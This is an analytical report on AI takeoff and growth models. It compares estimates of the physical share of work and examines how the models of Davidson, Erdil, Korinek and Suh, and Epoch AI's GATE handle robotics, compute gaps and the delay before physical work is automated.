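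In Kording and Marinescu's model, AI pushes workers out of cognitive tasks and into physical ones, and physical production becomes the bottleneck. They see one way out, which is for technology to turn physical services into virtual ones. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* gives a small example of this, in which one of its authors repaired household plumbing using photographs and Anthropic's Claude. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga argue that much of what a plumber sells is knowing which wrench to turn. Someone still has to do the physical work, but an amateur can do more of it, so its supply may be less fixed than the number of tradespeople suggests.

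### The range a modeller can defend

Turning every estimate round, so that it gives the part that is physical or that people can't do remotely, produces the following:

| Estimate | What counts as physical | Unit and weight | Place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (Barnett) | Not doable from home on a computer | Tasks, simple count | US | 66% |
| Dingel and Neiman | Not doable entirely at home | Jobs, headcount | US | 63% |
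| Dingel and Neiman | Not doable entirely at home | Jobs, wages | US | 54% |
| Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga | Anything not purely digital | Parts of tasks, hours | US | 51% |
| *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* | No digital version of the task | Tasks, simple count | US | 44% |
| Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga | Handling objects | Parts of tasks, hours | US | 36% |
| Kording and Marinescu | Manual occupations | Jobs, earnings | US | 30% |
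| Soares and colleagues | Not doable at home | Jobs, headcount | World | 82% |
| Garrote Sanchez and colleagues | Not doable at home, given internet access | Jobs, headcount | World | 80% |
| Garrote Sanchez and colleagues | Not doable at home, given internet access | Jobs, headcount | Low-income countries | 96% |

Pay-weighted estimates of the physical share of US work run from 30% to 54%, and a modeller can defend any starting value in that range. The lower end suits a model that counts only handling as physical, as Davidson's definition does. Handling takes up 36% of working hours but probably a smaller share of pay, because manual work pays less. The upper end suits a model in which AI can do only what a remote worker could. The worldwide share should be higher than the American one but below 80%.

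The results differ greatly across this range. Davidson's formula for the largest possible rise in output, with ρ = −0.5, implies that automating everything else could multiply output by up to 37 if physical work is 30% of the economy, about 6 if it is 54%, and just under 2 if it is 80%.

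## Davidson's takeoff model, 2023

This formula is part of a larger simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, which Davidson published in June 2023 with the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It is the original compute-centric model of takeoff, in which AI's abilities depend on effective compute. *GATE* later reused its FLOP gap. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets anyone rerun the simulation with different inputs.

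Davidson chose the model's parameter values when the largest training run had used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and when estimates of the AI market at $10 billion to $100 billion suggested that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive work. The dates the model produces are therefore of little use now, but its structure is still relevant, including the way it handles physical work.

### From training runs to output and back

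The model measures takeoff as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. It weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. The simulation repeats the same loop at each small time step.

Davidson's model starts with the effective compute used in the largest training run so far and uses a fixed curve to convert it into the share of cognitive tasks AI can do. In Davidson's best guess, AI can do 20% of these tasks after a training run of 10³² FLOP and all of them after 10³⁶, measured at the efficiency of 2020 algorithms. AI takes over a task once it is capable of doing it and there is enough computing power to replace everyone now doing it. In the simulation, a shortage of computing power for running AI rarely causes a delay.

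*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* represents AI working alongside people and machines with three CES functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and effective compute. Hardware research yields more FLOP per dollar, software research lets each FLOP accomplish more, and higher output pays for more chips. All three increase the effective compute in the next training run, which lets AI do more tasks.

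In the model, investors also "wake up" to AI's potential and invest more once it can readily automate about 6% of tasks. Inputs to hardware research then grow by about 17% a year instead of 4%, and the largest training run's share of the world's chips triples every year until it reaches a cap.

Davidson adds these parts one at a time, which shows how much each contributes. In a rough calculation without help from AI, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing four orders of magnitude takes eight years. In a fuller simulation of human investment, which includes more bottlenecks, the crossing takes about 12 years. Letting AI contribute to research and output cuts this to about five.

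### The FLOP gap

The FLOP gap is the four orders of magnitude between 10³² and 10³⁶. Davidson considers anything from about one to eight orders of magnitude plausible, and the evidence is thin. The language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. He guesses that two more improvements of that size would cross the gap, which suggests about five orders of magnitude. Studies of brain size suggest about two, if the pattern seen in the small differences between people holds for a brain ten times as large. Training might also have to include tasks that take months instead of seconds, which would push the gap above five.

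None of this evidence comes from robots. IQ tests don't measure how well someone handles a pipe, so a correlation between IQ and brain size is weak evidence of how much compute it takes to handle one.

An outside reviewer made a related objection in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. The gap is meant to span the useful tasks from easiest to hardest for AI, but some of the evidence covers only one kind of task. The reviewer argued that estimates from such evidence are at best lower bounds, so a modeller should use the largest of them instead of a value in between. Systems that learn by trial and error might need over four orders of magnitude more compute than language models, on top of a similar spread among the trial-and-error tasks themselves, so the total gap could exceed eight orders of magnitude. This matters for physical work because engineers often train robots by trial and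 error. The reviewer nevertheless thought there was a good chance that takeoff would be faster than the model predicts, because new training methods might bring sudden improvements that the model can't represent.

Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs, redrawing most of them when they implied that AI could already automate more than it evidently could. This lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, and the 10th to 90th percentiles ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years. He then adjusted the results by eye for sudden jumps in capability and for delays that the model leaves out:

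| Percentile | Model: years from 20% to 100% | Davidson's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 |

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a slightly longer median of 3.6 years. A slide presentation, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, simplifies the estimate to the size of the gap divided by the speed of crossing it. A gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude, crossed at 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, takes about three years, while a gap of eight crossed at 0.5 a year takes 16 years.

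### Robot control counts as cognitive work

The full *Takeoff speeds report* classifies both a plumber's understanding of what is under the sink and "deciding what specific actions to take second by second" as cognitive. Only the movement itself counts as physical.

A robot plumber needs a body and software that turns camera images into movements of that body. Davidson's model counts the software's work as cognitive, so AI that can do 100% of cognitive tasks can control a robot about as well as a human brain controls a human body. The model's endpoint therefore includes robot control, with no separate date for solving it, and the remaining physical lag is the time it takes to design, build and install the bodies. A modeller who measures the lag from when AI can do all remote work may find a longer one, because AI could master robot control later than remote work.

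AI can "readily" do a task only if organisations could profitably put it to use within a year of making that a priority. An AI that knows how to move a plumber's hands is of little use without a robot body, except perhaps to instruct a person through an earpiece. Read strictly, the endpoint therefore requires either robot bodies that are almost ready for use or a great many people taking instructions. The simulation doesn't check for either, and reaches 100% when the training run is large enough and there is enough compute to run the AI.

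A modeller who thinks robot control is unusually hard could try to represent this by raising the compute needed for the last tasks, but this would also lower the compute needed for the first ones. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, the simulation derives its whole automation curve from the FLOP gap and sets the distance from about 1% of tasks to 20% at half the distance from 20% to 100%. With the best-guess values, the first 1% needs about 10³⁰ FLOP. If the modeller moves full automation to 10³⁹ and leaves 20% at 10³², the gap widens to seven orders of magnitude and the first 1% needs only 10²⁸·⁵. The easiest office tasks then take about 30 times less compute to automate, and investors in the model respond earlier as a result. The curve would need a different shape to represent a group of hard physical tasks at the end.

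### Tasks that only capital can do

The model also represents physical work by reserving a fixed fraction of tasks for capital (machines and equipment), because thinking cannot replace, for example, the materials in a house. Capital does half the work of producing goods and services and 30% of the work in hardware research.

The *Takeoff speeds report* begins with a simple version for goods and services:

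Y = K^0.5 × L^(0.5(1−f)) × C^(0.5f)

K is capital, L is human labour, C is the effective compute that runs AI workers, and f is the fraction of cognitive tasks AI has taken over. Capital's half share in production slows growth but never stops it. When f is 1, doubling effective compute raises output by 41%, however much compute there already is. If effective compute grows at 100% a year, AI adds 50f percentage points to annual output growth, and this contribution alone reaches the 30% threshold for explosive growth when f is 0.6.

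The simulation itself uses a CES function, in which the bottleneck is stronger. With today's levels of capital K and cognitive work N both set to 1, its basic form is:

Y = ( α K^ρ + (1−α) N^ρ )^(1/ρ)

Here α is capital's share of the work. As AI grows without limit, the second term shrinks to zero, so output approaches α^(1/ρ) times its starting level and cannot exceed that without more capital or better technology.

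Davidson puts this ceiling at about 6 times current output in his summary and about 4 times in a footnote to the full report. A small change in ρ is enough to explain the difference. With α at 0.5, a ρ of −0.5 gives a ceiling of exactly 4, and a ρ of about −0.39 gives 6. He calls his estimates of these bottlenecks a "wild guess" based on weakly relevant evidence.

Davidson bases them on a thought experiment in which someone uploads the smartest human minds to computers and runs billions of copies at 100 times normal speed. The copies could speed up research enormously, but with today's technology and equipment they could increase the supply of goods and services much less. He therefore puts the ceiling for hardware research at about 100 times its present rate, compared with 6 times for output. Part of the difference comes from capital's smaller share of hardware research. With α at 0.3 and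 the same ρ as for output, the research ceiling would be about 22, so he must also be assuming that extra thinking makes up for missing equipment more easily in research than in production.

The *Takeoff speeds report* takes the same view of production when it estimates AI's advantages over human workers. It counts an AI as about 60 people in research, because the AI thinks faster, never sleeps and stays motivated, but as only six in goods production, where faster thinking is of little use.

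### Where the plumber's hands go

Neither treatment includes the physical work that people do. The *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges in an appendix that the model has no physical labour. It says a better model would have separate tasks for cognitive labour, physical labour and capital, with AI automating cognitive labour and robotics automating physical labour. The Full Takeoff Model includes only the automation of cognitive labour.

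The report suggests counting manual tasks as capital, and the reviewer asked it to state early on that the model handles robotics bottlenecks by raising capital's share. But the share Davidson chose allows for little manual work. Labour receives about half of world income, and he assigns all of that half to cognitive work, though he admits this is too high for the world economy. He cares more about the semiconductor industry, and argues that even a plumber is paid mainly for knowing what to do.

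The estimates of physical work's share of American pay in the previous section ran from 30% to 54%. Moving that much of labour's half over to capital lowers the ceiling considerably:

| Physical share of labour income | Capital's share of all work (α) | Ceiling, ρ = −0.5 | Ceiling, ρ = −0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as in the model | 0.50 | 4 times | 6 times |
| 30% | 0.65 | 2.4 times | 3 times |
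| 54% | 0.77 | 1.7 times | 2 times |

These ceilings are probably too low for an economy in which displaced office workers can take manual jobs, because the calculation holds the number of hands fixed. The upper rows also fit the model's definition better, since it counts much of a manual worker's skill as cognitive. Treating hands as capital also assumes that investors can buy more of them, which is possible only once someone has invented a good enough robot.

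*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* modifies Davidson's model so that some tasks can never be automated. In the long run, the task with the slowest productivity growth determines how fast the economy grows, but before then, automating the other tasks could still produce double-digit growth for decades.

The *Takeoff speeds report* describes how its simulation gets past the ceiling. Cheap cognitive work first raises output, and people reinvest part of the gain in buildings and machines. Capital then becomes the bottleneck, and both output and reinvestment level off. Growth picks up again only as general technology improves, and many decades pass before the stock of capital doubles every year. Davidson considers this unrealistically slow. In the model, AI speeds up research only on chips and algorithms, so it never helps design robots. He expects billions of AI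 workers would need much less time to design robot factories that could together reproduce themselves within a year.

The model therefore understates the physical lag at first and overstates it later. Output rises too early because the model leaves out the time needed to replace human manual labor. Once capital becomes the bottleneck, the slow period lasts too long because the model also leaves out the research that could end the shortage.

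### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson distinguishes capability takeoff, the speed at which AI's abilities grow, from impact takeoff, the speed at which AI changes the world. The median of 2.9 years is for capability takeoff. It requires AI that could replace all human cognitive work, along with enough computers to run it, but the AI doesn't have to be deployed. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example of a very fast capability takeoff with a slow impact takeoff, in which AI without a body goes from today's abilities to full cognitive ability in a month but then takes decades to affect GDP.

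A physical delay can affect the capability result by slowing hardware research, which needs equipment, and by slowing growth in output, which leaves less money for chips. The effect through output is usually small. If growth in output falls from 7% to 3% a year, spending on training runs grows four percentage points more slowly. By comparison, effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year even without AI's help, or about 115% in the continuous rates that Davidson uses. Most of the acceleration comes from research. In the median forecast, a year before full automation, output doubles every 0.7 years, while software efficiency doubles every 0.2 years and FLOP per dollar every 0.3.

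Davidson's sensitivity analysis fits this picture. He moved each input from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed, and ranked the inputs by their effect on takeoff speed:

1. The compute needed to train AI for all cognitive tasks.
2. The FLOP gap.
3. How much research loses when more people work on it at the same time.
4. How much software improves for a given amount of research.
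5. How much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy.
6. How far the cognitive tasks that AI can't yet do hold back research.
7. How far extra thinking time can make up for a smaller training run.

Capital's share of production isn't among them. The reviewer pointed out that changing one input at a time can mislead, because an input may matter more when the others are away from their default values. The ranking is also based on each input's effect on how many years it takes to reach a given capability. A ranking by effect on output could look quite different, because the ceiling applies directly to output.

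The model also forecasts how fast world output grows as full automation approaches:

| Years before AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks | Median doubling time of world output | Equivalent yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 3% |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 9% |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 169% |

Growth is already explosive two years before the endpoint. Davidson warns that the model has no delay between developing AI and deploying it, which strongly suggests that these growth rates are too high. The ceiling is another reason for caution, because a sixfold rise at fixed capital and technology is only about two and a half doublings. An economy that doubled every 0.7 years would complete them in under two years, and part of the rise would already have happened before growth became that fast.

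The same caution applies to AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's test of slow takeoff, which is whether world output will complete a four-year doubling before it begins a one-year doubling. The simulations in the *Takeoff speeds report* gave this a 74% chance with the standard training requirements and 49% with much lower ones. Because the test is based on output, leaving physical delays out of the model directly affects these results. If robots take years to build, a one-year doubling comes later, and a four-year doubling is more likely to come first.

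Davidson allows for some deployment delay by counting only tasks that organisations could adapt to AI within a year, which narrows the FLOP gap. The reviewer doubted that a smaller gap could represent real delays. A smaller gap and real delays both shorten the measured takeoff, but growth may follow a very different path in each case. Growth that speeds up without limit requires the delay between an invention and its use to shrink towards zero, and the reviewer wanted either an argument that this would happen or an explicit delay in the model. Davidson expects shorter delays in AI research and chip production than elsewhere, because businesses there face fewer regulations and don't have to persuade wary customers. He forecasts a takeoff about 30% longer than the simulation's, partly because of deployment delays.

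The model also reassigns displaced workers to new tasks immediately. In an online discussion of the report, Davidson agreed that this is wrong for an AI that takes over a whole job, such as trucking. He expected the error to matter more for the general economy than for AI research, so he thought it would change the capability forecast very little. It could, however, have a large effect on the model's estimates of output during a physical lag.

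Building the robots could cause further delays. A commenter on *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, a LessWrong post, expected new kinds of robots to run into temporary shortages of parts and materials that used to be plentiful. Davidson also generally expects AI's impact to lag behind its capability, but he makes an exception for AI well above human ability, which might remove the obstacles to its own deployment. Most of AI's effect on the world could then arrive quite suddenly. Whether that would include physical production depends on how quickly such an AI could get machines built, which the Full Takeoff Model has no equation for.

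## Erdil's estimate of how much compute physical tasks need

Davidson's model puts robot control on the same curve as office work, and an old argument by the roboticist Hans Moravec suggests that it belongs near the far end of that curve. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that programmers could fairly easily get a computer to match an adult at checkers or on an intelligence test, but found it difficult or impossible to give one "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". AI researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. In an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil turns it into an argument about compute.

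### Moravec's own numbers

Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. Animals have competed at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the human brain do both extremely well. Picking up a cup seems easy only because nearly everyone can do it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it, but they didn't notice because they had nothing better to compare themselves with before computers.

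Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, also estimated the size of the gap. He started from the retina, whose circuits for detecting edges and motion resemble robot vision programs. He estimated that matching a retina would take about a billion calculations a second, and scaled this up to ten trillion for the whole brain. By this estimate, an average computer of the time was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

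Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, raised the estimate for the brain to 100 trillion calculations a second. Computers were still a million times too slow, but the computing power a dollar could buy was doubling every year. A factor of a million is about 20 doublings, so he expected the gap to close in two or three decades. Hardware improved roughly on this schedule. Erdil puts the brain's raw processing power at about that of one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. But Moravec also thought that robots able to do almost any simple chore might exist by 2010, running on computers far slower than an H100. No such robots existed by then, so fast enough hardware was evidently not sufficient.

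### From evolution to a ranking of tasks

Erdil begins his explanation of what was missing by comparing the genome's capacity with the brain's. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so if each stores about a byte, like a parameter in an artificial neural network, the brain holds about 100 terabytes. The human genome, at less than a gigabyte, has room for the brain's architecture, its learning rules and some instincts, but is far too small to hold what an adult knows. Evolution therefore produced a system that learns, and the learning has to happen within a lifetime.

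This makes it possible to estimate how much compute it takes to train a brain. Synapses fire between 1 and 100 times a second, which gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and a 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds. Multiplying the two gives 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Leading AI systems are already trained with at least that much compute, and on far more data than any person sees. Erdil argues that they would already be superhuman if their algorithms were as good as the brain's.

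The brain must therefore have better algorithms, though only for some tasks. Many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer questions about them, which no human can do. Erdil expects the brain's advantage to be largest for skills that natural selection has had time to refine and that greatly affected survival or reproduction. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Basic communication is old, but an animal gains little from being good at it when the others are bad at it. The kind of reasoning that separates humans from chimpanzees evolved too recently to meet the first condition.

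Erdil suggests comparing the best people with the median person after equal training as a rough check of how heavily evolution has optimised a skill, because intense selection leaves little variation. One mathematician can be ten times as productive as another for genetic reasons, but nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as anyone else's. People tend to judge a skill easy when everyone is about equally good at it, which would explain why Moravec's paradox seems surprising.

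AI should take over a task earlier if the brain has little algorithmic advantage at it and plenty of training data exists. Erdil places the abstract parts of mathematics and science among the early tasks, along with software engineering, novels, music, digital art and parts of senior management. Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons come later. Teachers and pharmacists aren't in the late group, even though they generally work in person, because their jobs don't need unusual dexterity. A pharmacist's work can therefore count as physical if the test is whether people can do it from home, even though it isn't especially hard to automate by Erdil's criteria.

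AI's early success at writing software fits this ranking, but software is only one task on the list, and it also had the most training data.

A plumber and a mathematician have the same kind of brain and train it for about as long, so the argument implies that if AI used the brain's algorithms, neither job would need more compute than the other. Any extra compute that plumbing needs is due to today's algorithms being worse at movement than at language. A better algorithm could remove much of this extra requirement at once.

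In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) estimates how long it might take to find algorithms as good as the brain's. Physics limits the useful computation evolution could have done to about 10⁴⁵ FLOP, so a search of that size should be enough. By early 2025, AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP in total. Erdil assumes that this total would grow a thousandfold by 2030, and that the amount required is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between the 2025 total and 10⁴⁵. This gives about a 20% chance of success by 2030, which he halves to allow for errors in the reasoning. At the same pace, developers would cover the whole range in about 25 to 30 years. The algorithms they found would have to include those for controlling hands.

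### The lag as extra orders of magnitude

Erdil's essay ranks tasks without putting a number on the distance between them. A modeller who wants one can suppose that AI masters the last cognitive tasks at some level of effective compute, and that physical tasks need k orders of magnitude more. If effective compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year, then:

lag = k / g

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which puts the hardware part of g at 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. For software, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold efficiency gain each year, or one order of magnitude, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50 times. Adding the two gives a central g of 1.7. The slowest case in the table assumes that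 software doesn't improve and that training compute grows only as fast as quarterly sales of AI computing power, which Epoch AI estimates are growing 2.5 times a year.

| Growth of effective compute | g | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of chip sales, no software gains | 0.4 | 2.5 years | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
| Training compute alone | 0.7 | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 5.7 years | 8.6 years |
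| With software gains of 2 times a year | 1.0 | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| With software gains of 10 times a year | 1.7 | 7 months | 1.2 years | 2.4 years | 3.5 years |
| With software gains of 50 times a year | 2.4 | 5 months | 10 months | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |

A k of 6 corresponds to Moravec's gap from 1991, and a k of 4 is as large as Davidson's whole FLOP gap. Bara's factor of ten million gives a lag of about four years at the central growth rate, compared with 80 years under slower growth. The formula gives a lag of decades only if k is very large or growth is much slower.

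Slower growth is easier to defend because the software gains may not carry over to robots. Epoch AI attributes much of the measured progress in language models to better training data, and cleaner web text does little to help a robot grip objects. Some of the remaining progress comes from methods that help more in larger training runs. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in small experiments but 26 times less when the runs were 30 times larger. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a similar reason for doubting that software efficiency reduces compute needs evenly at every level of capability.

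If robot software improves more slowly than language software, k also grows while cognitive automation is still under way. Suppose physical tasks start two orders of magnitude behind, and efficiency improves tenfold a year for language but only threefold for robots. After four years the gap is about four orders of magnitude. It then closes at about 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, so the lag is three and a half years instead of 14 months.

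Recent disclosures from AI companies make g harder to estimate. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, well below what outsiders had often assumed. More of their improvement must have come from software. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well OpenAI's pretrained models predict a fixed set of data before any further training. The error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, so a g based on older trends may be too low. But the data come from OpenAI's own code, and this kind of measurement shows how well a model compresses text (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The faster improvement could bring cognitive automation sooner without shortening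 the wait for robots.

The formula also estimates only the time until AI could control the machines. The physical lag ends when machines are competitive on cost, and Erdil expects AI's cost advantage to shrink as it moves on to harder tasks. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the online research that AI agents do. An AI that had just learned plumbing might have no advantage. Epoch AI finds that chips' performance per dollar improves by 49% a year. At that rate, if the AI cost ten times too much to run, cheaper chips alone would take nearly six years to make it competitive. Better software could shorten that considerably.

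### A long tail of hard tasks

With a single k, every physical task is equally hard, though changing a tyre is presumably easier than clearing a blocked drain. Difficulty varies in the growth model in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). Each task has a complexity i, which they prefer to interpret as the computation a machine needs to perform it, and Φ(i) is the share of tasks with complexity up to i. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises exponentially, and only people can do the rest. The baseline model is about cognitive tasks, but they cite Moravec for the view that computation also limits physical automation, and they give walking on two legs over uneven ground as an example of a demanding task.

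The results depend on whether task complexity has an upper limit. If it does, machines eventually do every task. Korinek and Suh simulate this with full automation after 20 years and after five, and in both cases output ends up growing at 18% a year. If complexity instead follows a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year but never all of them. When that fraction is 1%, output and wages both grow at about 2% a year, much as they have in rich countries over the past century.

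Wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Automation pushes workers into fewer tasks and spreads the existing machines over more tasks. Eventually one more worker adds no more to output than one more unit of capital, and the wage drops to what that unit earns. With the paper's starting values and no new investment, this happens once machines can do 82% of tasks, and it leaves wages 64% below their starting level. Investment delays the drop by adding capital.

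Whether investment can keep up depends on how thick the tail is. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, wages grow fastest in the long run when 9% of the remaining tasks are automated each year, and they collapse when the rate exceeds 18%. If the threshold rises at the central rate of 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, the 18% limit is reached when each tenfold increase in effective compute automates about a tenth of the remaining tasks. The business-as-usual case requires a far thicker tail, in which the same increase automates only 0.6% of them.

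Korinek and Suh's fourth scenario most closely resembles a physical lag. AI quickly automates a large share of tasks, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse as displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks, then start to recover around year nine, when enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh attribute the tail to law or culture, but the mathematics would be the same if the remaining tasks were physical. Nearly all the lags in the table above are shorter than nine years, so robots could arrive before wages had recovered.

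### Whether the paradox is true

Everything so far assumes that physical tasks are harder for AI. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that nobody has tested this. A proper test would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot the results. Researchers instead remember the tasks that interest them and forget the thousands that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, and those that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. The remaining tasks will show an inverse relationship between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI, whether or not one exists across all tasks.

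This is a good objection to the paradox as a general law, but Erdil doesn't rely on one. He explicitly rejects the idea that difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are unrelated, since he thinks brains and artificial networks work in fundamentally similar ways. A model of the physical lag only has to assume that, within paid work, tasks requiring dexterity take more compute than tasks done at a screen. The value of k is a guess until someone tests that assumption, which they could do by sampling O\*NET tasks.

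Narayanan's example of computer vision is a stronger objection. Vision is ancient and vital to survival, so by Erdil's two evolutionary conditions it should be among the last skills that machines acquire. Yet object recognition improved dramatically around 2012, a decade before chatbots became fluent. Erdil could reply that there were plenty of labelled photographs to learn from, but that would attribute the order in which machines acquire skills more to data and less to evolution. The example also supports Erdil's argument about compute, since according to Narayanan the main ideas behind deep learning existed in the 1980s and the breakthrough came only when people started using graphics chips for AI.

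Narayanan also doubts that machines can acquire reasoning as a separate skill, without underlying common sense and perception. He considers open-ended reasoning in law and science largely unsolved. That part of his case has become harder to defend as AI has taken over real programming work, which is much messier than chess.

Narayanan thinks the paradox gives false comfort about robots, because a breakthrough could come as suddenly as it did in vision. Erdil's essay on first-principles forecasting reaches much the same conclusion. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do, and it didn't mention programming, mathematics or image generation. Erdil argues from these omissions that poor performance on a task AI can barely do is weak evidence about when AI will master it. Robots' clumsiness today therefore doesn't prove that k is large. Narayanan would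 still expect a long delay after a breakthrough, since factories took 40 years to replace steam with electricity, but that delay comes from adoption and is unrelated to k.

### Data and bodies

Robots also need things that more compute doesn't supply. In Vanderbilt University's *Dean Matthew Johnson-Roberson on the Automated Podcast* (2026), Johnson-Roberson argues that robotics has data and models but lacks a simple learning objective like the one that let language models scale quickly. A language model learns by predicting the next word in text that people have written, but there is no comparable record of what hands feel and do. Ryan Julian, who worked on robotics models at DeepMind, discusses a data bottleneck in ChinaTalk's *Why Robots are Coming*.

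The time robots would need to gather enough experience depends heavily on their algorithms, as a calculation from Erdil's figures shows. A person needs about a billion seconds of experience, which a thousand robots running continuously would collect in under 12 days. If the robots' algorithms needed a thousand times as much experience as a person, the same fleet would take 32 years. Compute can help by generating simulated experience, to the extent that simulations are realistic. Beyond that, the delay depends on how many robots are working, which k/g leaves out.

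Erdil counts data among the things that determine when AI masters a task. In the first essay, he expects better datasets, synthetic data and improved algorithms to close the remaining gap on tasks that resemble language. In the second, he writes that AI developers can already match the data a person sees in a lifetime for most tasks, but he doesn't say whether these include fixing a car.

Erdil says less about hardware. He mentions eyes and ears as part of the equipment that evolution refined alongside the brain, and fingers presumably belong on that list too. By contrast, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of the robotics company Physical Intelligence argue in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that robots are limited by their intelligence rather than their hardware. They have a stake in this view because their company builds that intelligence, but if they are right,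 existing robot bodies may be good enough for a great deal of work.

Someone would still have to build enough robots. Korinek and Suh model this delay in an extension where each kind of capital suits only one task and investors can't build it until machines are able to do that task. When machines become able to do a large group of tasks at once, none of the right equipment exists yet, so people keep doing the work for a while. They have computer chips in mind, but the equations would work equally well for robots.

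Erdil nearly concedes the point about data in his case for long timelines. In April 2025, his median forecast was that remote work would be fully automated in about 20 years, with roughly a 30% chance of it happening within ten. Twenty years looks long given the acceleration that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham describe and the growth in computing capacity. The largest data centre now has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips, more than a third of Erdil's estimate for all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024.

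Erdil doubts that AI researchers inside a data centre could speed up progress very much by thinking harder, because they would run short of real-world data and of computing power for experiments. These limits apply to robots at least as strongly as to office work. He expects the large acceleration only after AI has automated much of the economy, when higher output pays for more data and computing power. On his account, a long physical lag would partly prolong itself, because automation that stopped short of physical work would raise output by less and so pay for less of the data and equipment that robots need.

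## GATE, which puts every task on one scale

GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, grew out of Erdil's earlier prototype of this feedback between output and AI. Epoch AI released it in March 2025 with a website where anyone can change the assumptions. In GATE, AI can do physical tasks, like any others, once it has enough effective compute.

### The three modules

The first module turns money into effective compute. Investors can buy more chips or pay for research into better chips and software. A better chip design improves only future chips, while better software improves every chip already running. Research yields less as the technology approaches a limit, which by default is 10,000 times the 2025 level for software and 100,000 times for chips. Adding chips quickly is also very expensive, because a new chip factory takes about two years to build.

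The second module divides effective compute between training AI and running it as "digital workers". A digital worker is enough computation to replace one person at a given task.

The third module calculates world output. With the default values, it is:

Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

T combines the work that people and AI do on all tasks, using the CES function from the start of this report with ρ = −0.65. K is the stock of buildings and machines. General productivity, A, stays constant, so AI speeds up research only on chips and software. An optional input for land and natural resources is off by default.

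A single imaginary planner chooses, for each year, how much of the world's output people consume and how much goes into chips, research and ordinary capital, aiming for the most valuable stream of consumption over time. By default, the planner knows exactly how automation will unfold.

### One number for every task

GATE arranges all tasks in order of the effective compute needed to train an AI to do them. The share that AI can do, f, then follows from the effective compute C behind the largest training run:

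f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log C_start) / (log C_all − log C_start)

Below C_start, AI can do 10% of tasks. Above C_all, it can do everything. In between, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of percentage points. The defaults in *GATE* are:

| Parameter | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute to automate all tasks (C_all) | 10^36.5 FLOP | 10³³ to 10⁴¹ |
| Largest training run at the start of 2025 | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ |
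| Share of tasks automated at the start | 10% | 5% to 20% |
| FLOP gap fraction | 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Substitution parameter (ρ) | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 |
| Rise in running cost from easiest to hardest task | 9 orders of magnitude | 7 to 11 |

The FLOP gap fraction adapts Davidson's FLOP gap. Full automation is 10.8 orders of magnitude above the largest training run of early 2025, and automation takes place over the last 55% of that range. The gap is therefore 5.9 orders of magnitude, and C_start is about 10^30.6.

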